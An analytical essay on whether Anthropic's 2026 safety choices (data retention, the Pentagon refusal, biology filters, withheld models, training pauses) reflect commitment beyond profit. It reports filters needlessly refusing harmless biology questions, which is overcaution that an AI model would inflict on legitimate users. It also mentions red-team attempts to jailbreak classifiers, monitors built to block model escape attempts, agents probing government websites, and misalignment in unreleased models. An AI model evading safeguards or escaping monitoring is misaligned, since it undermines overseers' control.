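Many businesses had bought Claude with zero data retention, under which Anthropic discards prompts and answers after analyzing them. Anthropic withdrew this option for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when it released them in June 2026, and said it would keep all their traffic for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* told business readers to expect a huge adjustment as a result.

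Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains the reasoning. Anthropic believed that the most sophisticated attackers spread their work over many tasks, sessions and accounts. Someone with a stolen company password might ask for a list of machines on a network one day and a short program the next. Each request looks ordinary on its own, so detecting the attack requires a system with access to both. However, Anthropic did not claim that this took exactly 30 days.

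Anthropic tried to make the rule tolerable. It promised to record every time its staff looked at the data, in a log they could not alter, and to delete the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged something or the law required it to keep a copy. It also promised not to train its models on the data, and it exempted the latest version of Opus from the rule.

Many regulated companies still could not use Fable 5. Their own rules limit who may see legal papers, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety. They would have had to notify their customers and rewrite contracts before sending such material to Anthropic. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* lists financial institutions, health care providers and legal firms among those unable to adopt the models, and says Microsoft restricted its staff's use of them.

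Anthropic acknowledged in a company report that the policy would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", as quoted in Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. In August OpenAI, by contrast, offered eligible customers zero retention on its own most advanced models.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much the rule cost. A loss equal to 5% of third-quarter revenue would have been about $850 million, but outsiders can't confirm any such figure from the slowdown in growth, because Anthropic's models were also facing stronger competition. Some customers will have bought Opus instead, so the company kept part of the money. The rule also had some commercial benefit, because it could help customers discover stolen passwords and it reduced the chance that an attack carried out with Claude would embarrass Anthropic.

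Even so, a company that cared only about profit probably would not have made this rule, at least for banks and hospitals. They are among the best customers a developer can have, and they had told Anthropic what they needed. Much of the benefit went to strangers who might otherwise have been victims of an attack. The retention rule is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to risk sales for safety from June to August 2026. It would be better evidence if the company had published the sales it expected to lose.

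### How Anthropic made the rule acceptable

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), published on 1 September, announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which moves the stored data to cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic's software still searches the data for signs of misuse, but its staff no longer read it. When the software finds something suspicious, Anthropic receives only an alert, while the customer receives the details and decides what to do.

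Big customers played a large part in designing EFS. More than 100 companies advised on it, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. The head of information security at Wells Fargo told Help Net Security that EFS "gives us exactly what we asked for". Anthropic doesn't charge for it, and Jon Turow, who runs safeguards for its most capable models, expects the cost of the extra storage to be "immaterial".

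The system was not ready in September, so Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until it was. An early version of EFS followed on 23 November.

| Period in 2026 | Where eligible customers' prompts were kept | Who could read flagged material | Obstacle for regulated buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to August | with Anthropic, for 30 days | Anthropic's staff | large |
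| September to the arrival of EFS | nowhere | nobody | none |
| After the arrival of EFS | in the customer's cloud, for 30 days | the customer | small |

For roughly twelve weeks, Anthropic went without a safeguard that it had called necessary in June. It could still check each request as it arrived, but it had argued that such checks would miss the most sophisticated attacks. It may have judged that large, well-known companies were unlikely to attack anyone and would guard their own passwords. It may also have decided that a few months of better monitoring were not worth the sales it was losing, especially after OpenAI's offer in August. If the first explanation is right, it is unclear why Anthropic had not exempted those companies in June.

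The fall in net cost can be illustrated in the units of the worked model, where a good reputation is worth at most 30. Suppose the customers who rejected the June rule would have brought in a profit of 100, of which half went to Opus and Anthropic lost the other half. If monitoring saved the company 10 by preventing embarrassing attacks, the net cost was 40. That is more than a good reputation is worth, so a profit-seeking developer would have dropped the rule. Under EFS the customers return. If the new system costs 8 to build and run and still saves 10, Anthropic gains 2, and any developer in its position would adopt it.

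A developer committed to safety has good reason to look for a design like this, because it can afford to keep a safeguard that customers accept. If EFS works as well as the June rule, Anthropic recovered its sales without giving up any safety.

EFS may not work quite as well, though. A bank that receives an alert about a stolen password will act on it, because the bank is the victim. It has less reason to investigate an employee whose questions about viruses threaten only strangers, and Anthropic can't read the transcript to check. If the software examines each customer's storage separately, it will also struggle to spot an attacker who uses stolen accounts at several companies. Anthropic has given few details about how the searches work, so outsiders can't yet say how much protection it gave up to win the sales.

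### The Pentagon's terms

Government departments also buy AI, and Anthropic's views on safety had already caused it trouble with the Trump administration. Kahn reported in 2025 that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of exaggerating dangers to get regulations that suited it. Officials also disliked its support for a California law that makes developers disclose how they guard against catastrophes.

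The dispute became much more serious in February 2026. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk".

Most business customers welcome limits on what a supplier's model will do, because the limits protect them from leaks and lawsuits. The Pentagon wanted the supplier to remove its limits and leave the law as the only restriction. When a buyer sets such terms, a developer loses money by refusing, and one interested only in that contract would sign.

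The government did care about other kinds of safety. In June the Department of Commerce restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* recounts that users had apparently got around Fable's safeguards shortly before, although it is unclear how that led to the order. The government later lifted the restrictions. Anthropic must have lost sales while the models were off, but not by choice, so the episode isn't evidence about its motives.

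### What the refusal cost and what it brought back

According to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the company told investors that it might suffer "material revenue losses" from the president's order and the designation. It also expected harm among private customers, some of whom might delay or decline purchases, while others might demand extra protection in their contracts. If the dispute drove away private customers worth 2% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, the company would lose about $665 million.

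The company's total revenue shows no sign of such a loss. The table combines figures from the amended prospectus with 2025 figures from Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. The first two rows are estimates calculated by subtraction.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth over the quarter before | Events that may have cost sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | about $2.0 billion | | |
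| January–March 2026 | about $4.7 billion | roughly 130% | the president's order and the Pentagon's designation |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | Fable 5's retention rule; export restrictions |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | retention rule until September; stronger rivals |

Revenue grew faster in the quarter after the order than in the quarter of the order itself, which rules out a collapse in private demand but not a smaller loss. If the lost federal business would have been worth $500 million a year, the loss would be $125 million a quarter. Revenue rose by $6.8 billion between the first quarter and the second, so a loss of that size would not be visible in the totals, nor would an equal gain from people who signed up because they admired the refusal.

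Such a gain is plausible. Someone who dislikes government surveillance can reward Anthropic by subscribing, and may later recommend Claude at work. The company says much of its business adoption begins this way. At $20 a month, Anthropic would need about 2.1 million new subscribers who stayed for a year to replace $500 million. That is a lot for a product that had tens of millions of users in late 2025, most of whom presumably paid nothing. A burst of downloads after a news story would not be enough to show that goodwill had covered the loss, but renewals a year later would be much better evidence.

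The refusal could also benefit Anthropic financially by helping it keep employees. In September 2026 the company had about 5,300 employees and more than $6.6 million in annual revenue for each. If agreeing to the Pentagon's terms had led 2% of them, about a hundred people, to quit, their share of revenue would be around $700 million a year. This average is a crude guide to what a departure would cost, and a company can usually replace people. But Anthropic's business depends on a small number of researchers, so a profit-seeking chief executive might well refuse a contract that the staff found repugnant.

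Because the refusal also brought Anthropic goodwill and staff loyalty, it is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested, but still strong. A profit-seeking developer would have refused only if it expected these rewards to outweigh an order covering the whole federal government, a designation that could frighten private customers, and the lasting hostility of the administration that regulates it. Anthropic could not have known in February how far the government would go, but it was already on bad terms with the White House and could see that refusing was risky, while signing would have avoided the immediate danger.

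The refusal is mainly evidence of Anthropic's views on surveillance and weapons. A company can feel strongly about both and still take risks in developing its models. That same month, Anthropic loosened an earlier pledge to pause development. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said then that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. She also thinks it has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm chatbots do now.

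The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August 2026 a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic and ruled that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. In September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation. By the time the prospectus appeared in late October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

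A final victory would return some of what Anthropic lost, but it would not weaken the evidence from February, when the company had to decide without knowing how the courts would rule. Outsiders could infer less from later refusals, though. Once developers know that the courts will protect them from this kind of punishment, they lose little more than the contract when they turn down military work, and more of those who refuse may be motivated by how customers and staff will react.

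## Filters against help with biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic lost one very large customer when it refused the Pentagon's terms. A filter against help with weapons costs a developer a little on every request, even though almost everyone sending them is harmless. These filters, also called safeguard classifiers, are separate models that screen requests or answers and block dangerous ones. They back up refusal training in case someone gets the chatbot to give an answer it was trained to withhold.

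### How a filter screens a conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built its filters. The researchers began with a "constitution", a plain-English list of what to allow and block. The one for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not help acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote example requests and answers for every category. The researchers rephrased and translated these for variety, added harmless material, and trained two classifiers on the result.

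One classifier checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the chatbot writes it. After each token, the second classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and if the estimate passes a set threshold, the answer stops. A lower threshold stops more harmful answers but also more harmless ones.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its filters and offered up to $15,000 for success. They spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about weapons, but nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unfiltered model would give. That version refused far too many ordinary requests, so the researchers built a lighter one for chemical weapons. In an automated test, the lighter version blocked over 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the chatbot without filters.

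A developer doesn't know in advance which users are dangerous, so the filter has to check every exchange with the models it covers. The cost therefore grows with the developer's sales, no matter how few attackers there are.

A bank that uses the chatbot for customer service gets the same answers with or without the filter. The filter makes the bank's staff a little safer from a biological attack, as it does everyone else, but they would be just as safe if the bank bought from a competitor and other customers paid for the filter, so the bank has no commercial reason to pay extra for it.

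### The cost of running one

The lighter filter increased the computing needed to answer requests by 23.7%, and refusals on Anthropic's public chatbot rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about one more refusal in every 260 requests. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the extra computing and refusals had limited the system's use, and they reduced both in stages.

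They first replaced the two classifiers with one that checks the answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but cost about 50% more to run. They then put a cheaper classifier in front of it, which checks every exchange and passes on only the tenth that look suspicious. If the cheap check costs 1 per exchange and the expensive one costs 3, the average cost is 1 + (0.1 × 3) = 1.3 instead of 3. Finally, they added a probe, which costs almost nothing to run because it is a simple formula applied to numbers the chatbot already computes while writing its answer.

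The finished system used one-fortieth as much computing as the single classifier. Since that classifier used 50% more than the earlier system, the finished system used about 1/27 as much as the earlier one. By this rough calculation, the added computing falls from 23.7% to about 0.9%. That fits Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4, reported in *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chips for language models. In a trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests.

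Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that filters against biological weapons made up close to 5% of total inference costs (the cost of running models for users) in some models, and that they cut into Anthropic's margins. This figure and the 1% can both be right. Some models may still have had older filters in January, and the same filter takes a larger share of the total cost when the model is cheaper. A filter that costs $1 to run is 1% of the total if the model costs $99 to run, and 5% if the model costs $19.

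To compare these shares with revenue, we assume that inference cost $16.62 billion, half of the $33.24 billion that Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026. The share of that bill to which the filter applies in each row of the table is also an assumption.

| Assumed cost of filters | Cost over nine months | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the whole inference bill | $831 million | 2.5% |
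| 5% of half the bill, nothing on the rest | $416 million | 1.25% |
| 1% of the whole bill | $166 million | 0.5% |

If inference cost only a quarter of revenue, every figure would halve. Amodei's 5% applied only to some models, so the top row is probably too high.

A reputation for safety could plausibly add 1% to Anthropic's revenue, which would cover the cheapest of these if half of the extra sales were profit. Recovering $831 million would take a 5% increase, which is harder to believe, especially since part of any increase would come from Anthropic's other safety work.

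### The cost to biologists

The filter needlessly refuses only one request in 2,000 (0.05%), but those refusals fall on a small group. If 1% of requests are about biology and all the needless refusals are among them, the filter needlessly blocks 5% of biology requests. At the older overall rate of 0.38%, it would block 38%.

The filter on Fable 5 was much stricter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. When the filter blocks a query, the less capable Opus 5 answers instead. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected complaints from July, including one from a doctor who asked for the top unanswered questions in cancer research. Some users threatened to cancel their subscriptions.

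In an anonymous test published on the site seconds0, Fable 5's launch filter blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions. It blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology but only 11 of the 15 on virology. A filter aimed closely at weapons would have blocked more of the virology questions than the high-school biology ones, so at least some of the lost business came from poor targeting.

Even a well-designed filter would block many innocent people. In the earlier example on refusals, a committed developer refused when the chance of malice was above 1%. If the possible harm is an epidemic, which the developer considers 100,000 times worse than turning away an innocent user, it refuses when the chance is above about one in 100,000. Nearly everyone it then turns away is innocent. Anthropic describes a similar "safety margin" of requests that it blocks even though they are very likely harmless.

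In August Anthropic retrained the filter on a rewritten constitution, which cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Health questions and coursework benefited most. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers still could not use Fable 5 for their work. One difficulty is that drug research often starts with something dangerous, as when research on snake venom led to the blood pressure drug captopril.

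Fable 5 isn't the only model with this problem. For *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models how a soap-like substance helps remove human cells from clinical samples before scientists look for microbes in them. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 answered for $2.15, and Quick, a molecular biologist, gave its report 75%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), scored 85% on its highest setting for five cents. This was one question graded by one person, but a biologist who gets this result has little reason to go back to Opus 5.5.

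Professionals can apply to an Anthropic verification programme for less restrictive filters, but many legitimate researchers still run into blocks. Anthropic admits in its Public Benefit Report of October 2026, which Davis quotes in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, that the programmes aren't available on every plan or platform and that the review "can take days or weeks". DeepSeek, by comparison, finished its report for Quick in three and a half minutes.

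Amodei has described these losses as painful. In a reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which Zvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he listed the biological filters among the company's costliest decisions of the past year and wrote that competitors "sometimes sell against us" by advertising more permissive models. He had a reason to stress the cost, since he was defending his company against criticism, but the complaints from biologists support him. The lost profit could easily match the computing bill. If the filters drove away customers worth 1% of revenue, it would come to another $166 million over the nine months, on the same assumptions.

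### What a catastrophe would cost the developer

Filters also protect the developer. If someone used Claude to start an epidemic, the lawsuits and political reaction could destroy Anthropic, which was worth about $2 trillion when its shares began trading. If a filter lowered the annual chance of Anthropic's destruction by one in 10,000, it would save shareholders an expected $200 million a year, close to the annual cost of the cheapest filter in the table. The most expensive filter would have to lower that chance by about one in 1,800 to save as much as it costs.

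Nobody knows the real probability of an attack, but a profit-seeking owner of a $2 trillion company has reason to want a filter even if an attack is unlikely. The owner would still buy too little protection, because the company can't lose more than it is worth. If each life is valued at $10 million, an epidemic that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm.

This motive was much weaker when Anthropic introduced the filters in May 2025. Investors then valued the company at about $60 billion, so the same reduction in risk was worth only $6 million a year to them, unless they already expected the company to become enormous. Introducing the filters is therefore better evidence of commitment than keeping them today.

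The filter on Fable 5 paid off sooner. Anthropic explained that without a very broad filter, it would have had to hold the model back for weeks or months while it developed a more precise one. Blocking nearly all biology let it start selling to programmers and banks straight away. Anthropic sold less than it would have with no filter, but more than if it had waited. Some of what biologists put up with that summer therefore resulted from the decision to launch early.

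### Goodwill from regulators and investors

Strict filters might earn a developer gentler treatment from regulators, though any goodwill Anthropic gained seems to have been limited. In 2026, the government restricted exports of Fable 5 within days of its launch, when the model's biology filter was at its strictest. Forkast, a trade publication, argued before Anthropic's listing that being seen as the responsible steward also gave the company a story to tell investors.

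Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist, argues that Anthropic is partly responsible for this because it compared AI to nuclear weapons and asked for regulation. The biologist mainly fears that governments will require filters like Fable 5's on every model. Such a rule could help Anthropic commercially, because it already has the filters, while developers of open-weight models would find it very hard to comply.

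Anthropic has asked for some rules that would not help it. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and publish the results, but compliance would not by itself protect them from lawsuits. A company mainly seeking legal protection would have asked for that protection. However, making a proposal requires little sacrifice, and Calvin criticized a later draft bill from Anthropic because it would have overridden significant parts of state law.

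### What the law requires

If the law required every developer to run a filter, running one would be no evidence of a developer's motives. For example, even a developer that cared only about profit would buy a filter with a net cost of 80 to avoid an expected fine of 85.

The laws in force are less specific than that. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including help with biological and chemical weapons. It doesn't require filters. A developer that has promised a filter in its framework must revise the framework and publish its reasons before removing it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, far less than the costs in the table. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027.

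The EU's AI Act has larger penalties. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks to the public, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Even on nine months of Anthropic's revenue, that would be about $1 billion, more than any cost in the table. The EU code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, lists filtering requests and answers as a possible measure. A profit-seeking developer would buy a filter to avoid a fine that large if it thought regulators would impose one, but a cheaper safeguard might satisfy them.

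Amodei wrote in January 2026, the month SB 53 took effect, that nothing required companies to keep their filters. In September, Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, made a similar point about five cases in which Anthropic had voluntarily blocked scientists who had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons.

Running a filter is still some evidence of a developer's commitment to safety, but the law has made it weaker evidence than it was in May 2025, before SB 53 existed. As regulators settle what they expect, the useful evidence will be whatever a developer does beyond that. If a filter costing 60 satisfies the law and a developer runs one costing 100, only the extra 40 can show commitment.

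### Which developers run filters

*Exstill* reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each described how they screen traffic. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select which exchanges to pass to a slower model that reasons about safety. To avoid delays, OpenAI sometimes runs that model separately from the conversation, so an answer can reach the user before the check is complete.

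Amodei gave some other companies credit for adopting filters but noted that not every company had, without naming any. He feared a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company saves money by removing its filter and everyone ends up less safe. As more companies removed their filters, even a committed developer would have less reason to keep paying for its own, because a filter on one model achieves little if an attacker can get the same help from another. Anthropic defends the filter on Fable 5 partly by citing its finding that the model could give a malicious user capabilities they couldn't get anywhere else.

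Open-weight developers can run a filter on their own websites, but not on copies of the model that other people download. They can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. General-purpose open models seem to have few restrictions on ordinary biology, since all four that Constantinides and Quick tested answered the question. Their developers save the cost of filtering and attract the biologists whom Anthropic turns away.

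Anthropic doesn't treat all its models alike either. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three of them on assessing biological sequences, some of which coded for toxins.

| Model | Refused toxins | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

These refusals may come from the models' training as well as from filters. Haiku is the smallest and cheapest of the three, so Anthropic may have judged it too weak to help an attacker much. That doesn't explain the difference between Sonnet and Opus. Opus refused to help with nearly as many toxins as Sonnet, with about a sixth as many needless refusals. A developer can therefore spare biologists most needless refusals while keeping most of the protection, and both kinds of developer would want to do that.

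They would differ more over failures to block dangerous requests, which customers don't report. Biologists complained about Fable 5 as soon as it blocked them. But from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models, and the company overlooked the problem in its first Risk Report, in February 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later had a model search the conversations. Staff read the 62 flagged ones that the company could not attribute to its own teams or testers, and found no clear misuse.

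The gap looks like an error, since it saved Anthropic little money. But it shows that a filter can be off for months without any outsider noticing, so a developer that wanted to save money could quietly weaken its filters. Anthropic disclosed the failure in its August Risk Report, and according to The Next Web, no competitor has published anything comparable about its safeguards. The lack of such reports doesn't show whether competitors' filters are more or less reliable than Anthropic's.

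Judging by what these companies do, profit alone would probably lead a large developer to run a cheap filter that rarely bothers paying customers, because it has a valuable business to protect and European fines to avoid. The same motive would probably lead a small developer, or one that gives its model away, to run no filter. The block on professional virology, toxicology and drug design that remained after the August update is the hardest part of Anthropic's filtering to explain by profit. By then the model was on sale and Anthropic had fixed the most embarrassing refusals, but it was still turning away drug companies, which can afford its prices and buy from its competitors.

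## Models held back and training paused

Holding back a whole model should be among the most expensive things a developer can do for safety. The developer earns nothing from the model during the delay, and competitors can win over its customers. A filter that blocks virology, by comparison, turns away only a small group of customers. A long delay should therefore be good evidence of commitment to safety.

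But developers also delay products for ordinary reasons. A model may have bugs, or the company may lack the computers to run it for everyone. Outsiders rarely know the reason for a delay, so a company that wasn't ready to sell loses nothing by claiming it was being careful.

### What a week of delay costs

Anthropic's prospectus reportedly attributes over 80% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 to model versions released in the previous six months. Financial Express gives that quarter's revenue as $16.96 billion, so the new versions brought in more than $13.5 billion, or just over $1 billion a week.

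A delay would have cost much less than that. If the new versions had come out later, many customers would have kept using the old ones. Anthropic would have lost only the extra revenue the new versions brought in, which depends on how much customers would have spent without them.

| Share of this revenue that older versions would have kept | Revenue lost per week of delay |
|---|---|
| 90% | about $104 million |
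| 75% | about $261 million |
| 50% | about $522 million |

Nobody outside the company knows which row is closest, and the loss would grow if some customers left for a competitor and never came back. The loss also depends on when competitors catch up. Suppose a model sells best until a rival matches it, and the rival will do so 26 weeks from now regardless of when the model is released. A four-week delay then removes about 15% of the period when the model sells best. If the rival can start work only after seeing the model, that period starts and ends four weeks later, and the developer loses far less.

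Pausing training costs money in a different way, because it may leave computers idle. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing. Its computing and infrastructure expenses reached $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. If a pause left a tenth of the computing capacity behind those expenses idle for two weeks, the company would waste about $150 million.

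A company short of capacity might waste nothing, though, because it could use the idle computers to serve customers. Anthropic seems to have been in this position. It obtained $5 billion of capacity through short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than long-term ones, and it named the short-term commitments as a main cause of its operating loss that quarter.

A long pause could do more lasting damage. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI systems improve their successors, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. On that view, a developer that stops training for three months also falls behind in research for the following model.

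### Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic did not launch Claude until March 2023. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explained that the company chose to use the model for safety research first, and began to offer it once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

Amodei later gave a fuller account on a podcast, saying the company had worried that releasing Claude would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely, NDTV reports. He called the decision "very commercially expensive" and thought it had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. CSET calls the delay an installment cost because of this lost revenue.

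The strength of this evidence depends on how much Anthropic expected to lose in 2022, before anyone knew how many people wanted a chatbot. If it saw a 5% chance of a consumer lead worth $10 billion, the expected loss was $500 million. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a June 2026 essay on Anthropic's share offering, puts the company's value at about $4 billion as late as September 2023, so the expected loss would have been about an eighth of that. If Anthropic saw only a 0.5% chance, the expected loss was $50 million, which a small research company might have given up just to avoid the trouble of running a public service.

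The timing suggests that Claude was not quite ready for sale. Anthropic took more than three months to launch it after ChatGPT came out, even though ChatGPT's release had already started the arms race that Amodei feared. Some of the earlier delay may also have had practical causes.

Publicity is a poor explanation of why Anthropic did not launch first. Anthropic mentioned the decision in only two sentences of a very long post, about a year after it had trained the model. It gained credibility with people who follow AI policy, as CSET's use of the example shows, but that was worth little compared with even a small chance of leading the consumer market. Restraint is the best explanation, although Anthropic's executives probably did not expect to give up anything close to what ChatGPT turned out to be worth.

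### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. It instead gave selected technology companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing. *The Deferral Trap*, published by the University of Maryland, describes the aim as letting defenders get ahead before less careful actors had the same capabilities.

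AllMind's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, 99% of them still unfixed. The model also produced a working attack on the Firefox browser 72% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the previous model. Anyone with access could have looked for the same flaws, so there was a good reason to give software makers time to fix them first.

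The wait lasted only nine weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, the first model of this class that anyone could buy, with filters on biology and cybersecurity requests. If holding back cost $100 million a week, the wait cost $900 million. But Anthropic's revenue more than doubled that quarter, so outsiders can't see a loss of that size in the totals.

Few companies could add computers as fast as Anthropic's sales were growing, and a shortage of computers could have made the loss from holding Mythos back much smaller. Suppose a group of computers earns $10 an hour running an older model and would earn $12 running Mythos. If every computer is already busy, holding Mythos back costs $2 an hour rather than $12. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists a shortage of computers among its risks, but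 that doesn't show that a shortage was the deciding factor in April.

Critics suspect marketing, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also advertising how capable it is. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares the episode with OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2, an early language model that it then released in stages. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, made the public case for that decision. The Associated Press story on Boston 25 News suggests that AI's enormous risk and potential are in some ways Anthropic's main selling point.

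The restricted access itself also attracted customers. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that about 200 organizations had access by June, up from 40 or 50 in early accounts. Investors raised their valuation of Anthropic from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in late May. Revenue growth can explain most of that rise, but the publicity about Mythos probably helped.

A company that wanted only publicity could have announced the danger and started selling a filtered model the same week. Anthropic also gave its partners $100 million in credits, though these might cost it only $50 million to provide. The partners included Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which are important to its business anyway.

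Avoiding liability is a better commercial explanation than publicity for holding Mythos back. If criminals had used Mythos against thousands of unpatched flaws, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and an angry government. A profit-seeking developer would probably have held the model back for some weeks too, especially if it had no spare computers to run it on. Holding back Mythos is therefore weaker evidence of commitment than holding back Claude in 2022, even though the danger from Mythos was much better documented.

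Around the same time, Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, starting in early April, according to Gizmodo. If each engineer's time is worth $1 million a year, five months of their work comes to about $63 million, and the company also lost the features they would have built. The move brought Anthropic no publicity, and the company disclosed it only on 31 August, after its security incidents had become news. The move came first, so it can't have been a response to them. The work still had a commercial return, because a company that sells agents to banks needs good security.

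### The pauses of August and September 2026

Both companies slowed some of their work in the weeks after the security incidents they disclosed in July.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | slows the release of Astra | |
| 14 August | | says it need not pause if it follows its safeguards |
| 18 August | announces a two-week pause in some training; its largest planned run stays on hold | |
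| 28 August | restarts the large run | |
| 31 August | | discloses that it paused some training and outside security tests |
| late September | pauses training of its latest models | |

OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached that conclusion the night before the announcement. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models for this reason.

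The 18 August pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI said that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable, and that it wanted time to improve its monitoring and strengthen its test environments. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the break-in had probably cost $4 million to $15 million. The pause may have cost far more. If OpenAI earned as much from new models as Anthropic does, and the pause delayed the next one by a full two weeks, the middle row of the first table implies a loss of about $520 million in revenue. But OpenAI also had to build stronger protections against misuse before it could sell Astra, and if that work took longer than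 the pause, the pause did not delay Astra's release.

OpenAI's need to repair trust explains most of what it did in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both companies were preparing to sell shares and that several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort but argued that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. A second break-in would have hurt OpenAI more than a short delay, so a profit-seeking company in its position would have paused too.

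Anthropic's pauses had a similar purpose. The company told Axios that it needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. Product teams also stopped developing new features. Anthropic explained the pauses afterwards, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which makes publicity less likely as the original motive. But it published that post 13 days after OpenAI's announcement, so competition with OpenAI may have influenced the timing.

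Some of what the companies built during these weeks will help them sell agents. Fortune (2026) describes an Anthropic system that monitors a model as it works, blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape and alerts a human. OpenAI's version warns staff within 30 minutes and pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. A bank that gives an agent access to its accounts would want similar safeguards.

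Counting pauses is a poor way to compare developers' commitment to safety, since a developer may pause because it has a worse problem, and one that monitors its models well may seldom need to. By that count, OpenAI looked more cautious than Anthropic that August, a reversal of their usual roles. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", while Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the behavior that would call for a pause. If Anthropic was right, it had less need to stop.

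Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called OpenAI's pause a positive sign. She takes pacing to mean that developers give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, either by choice or because they have to. Voluntary and forced delays are equally good for her purposes, but only voluntary ones reveal much about a company's motives.

In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed American government websites. The company said it would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. An open-ended pause is riskier for a business than a two-week one, because competitors may gain a lead that nobody can estimate in advance. It is therefore somewhat better evidence about the company's motives, although OpenAI was again responding to an embarrassing incident.

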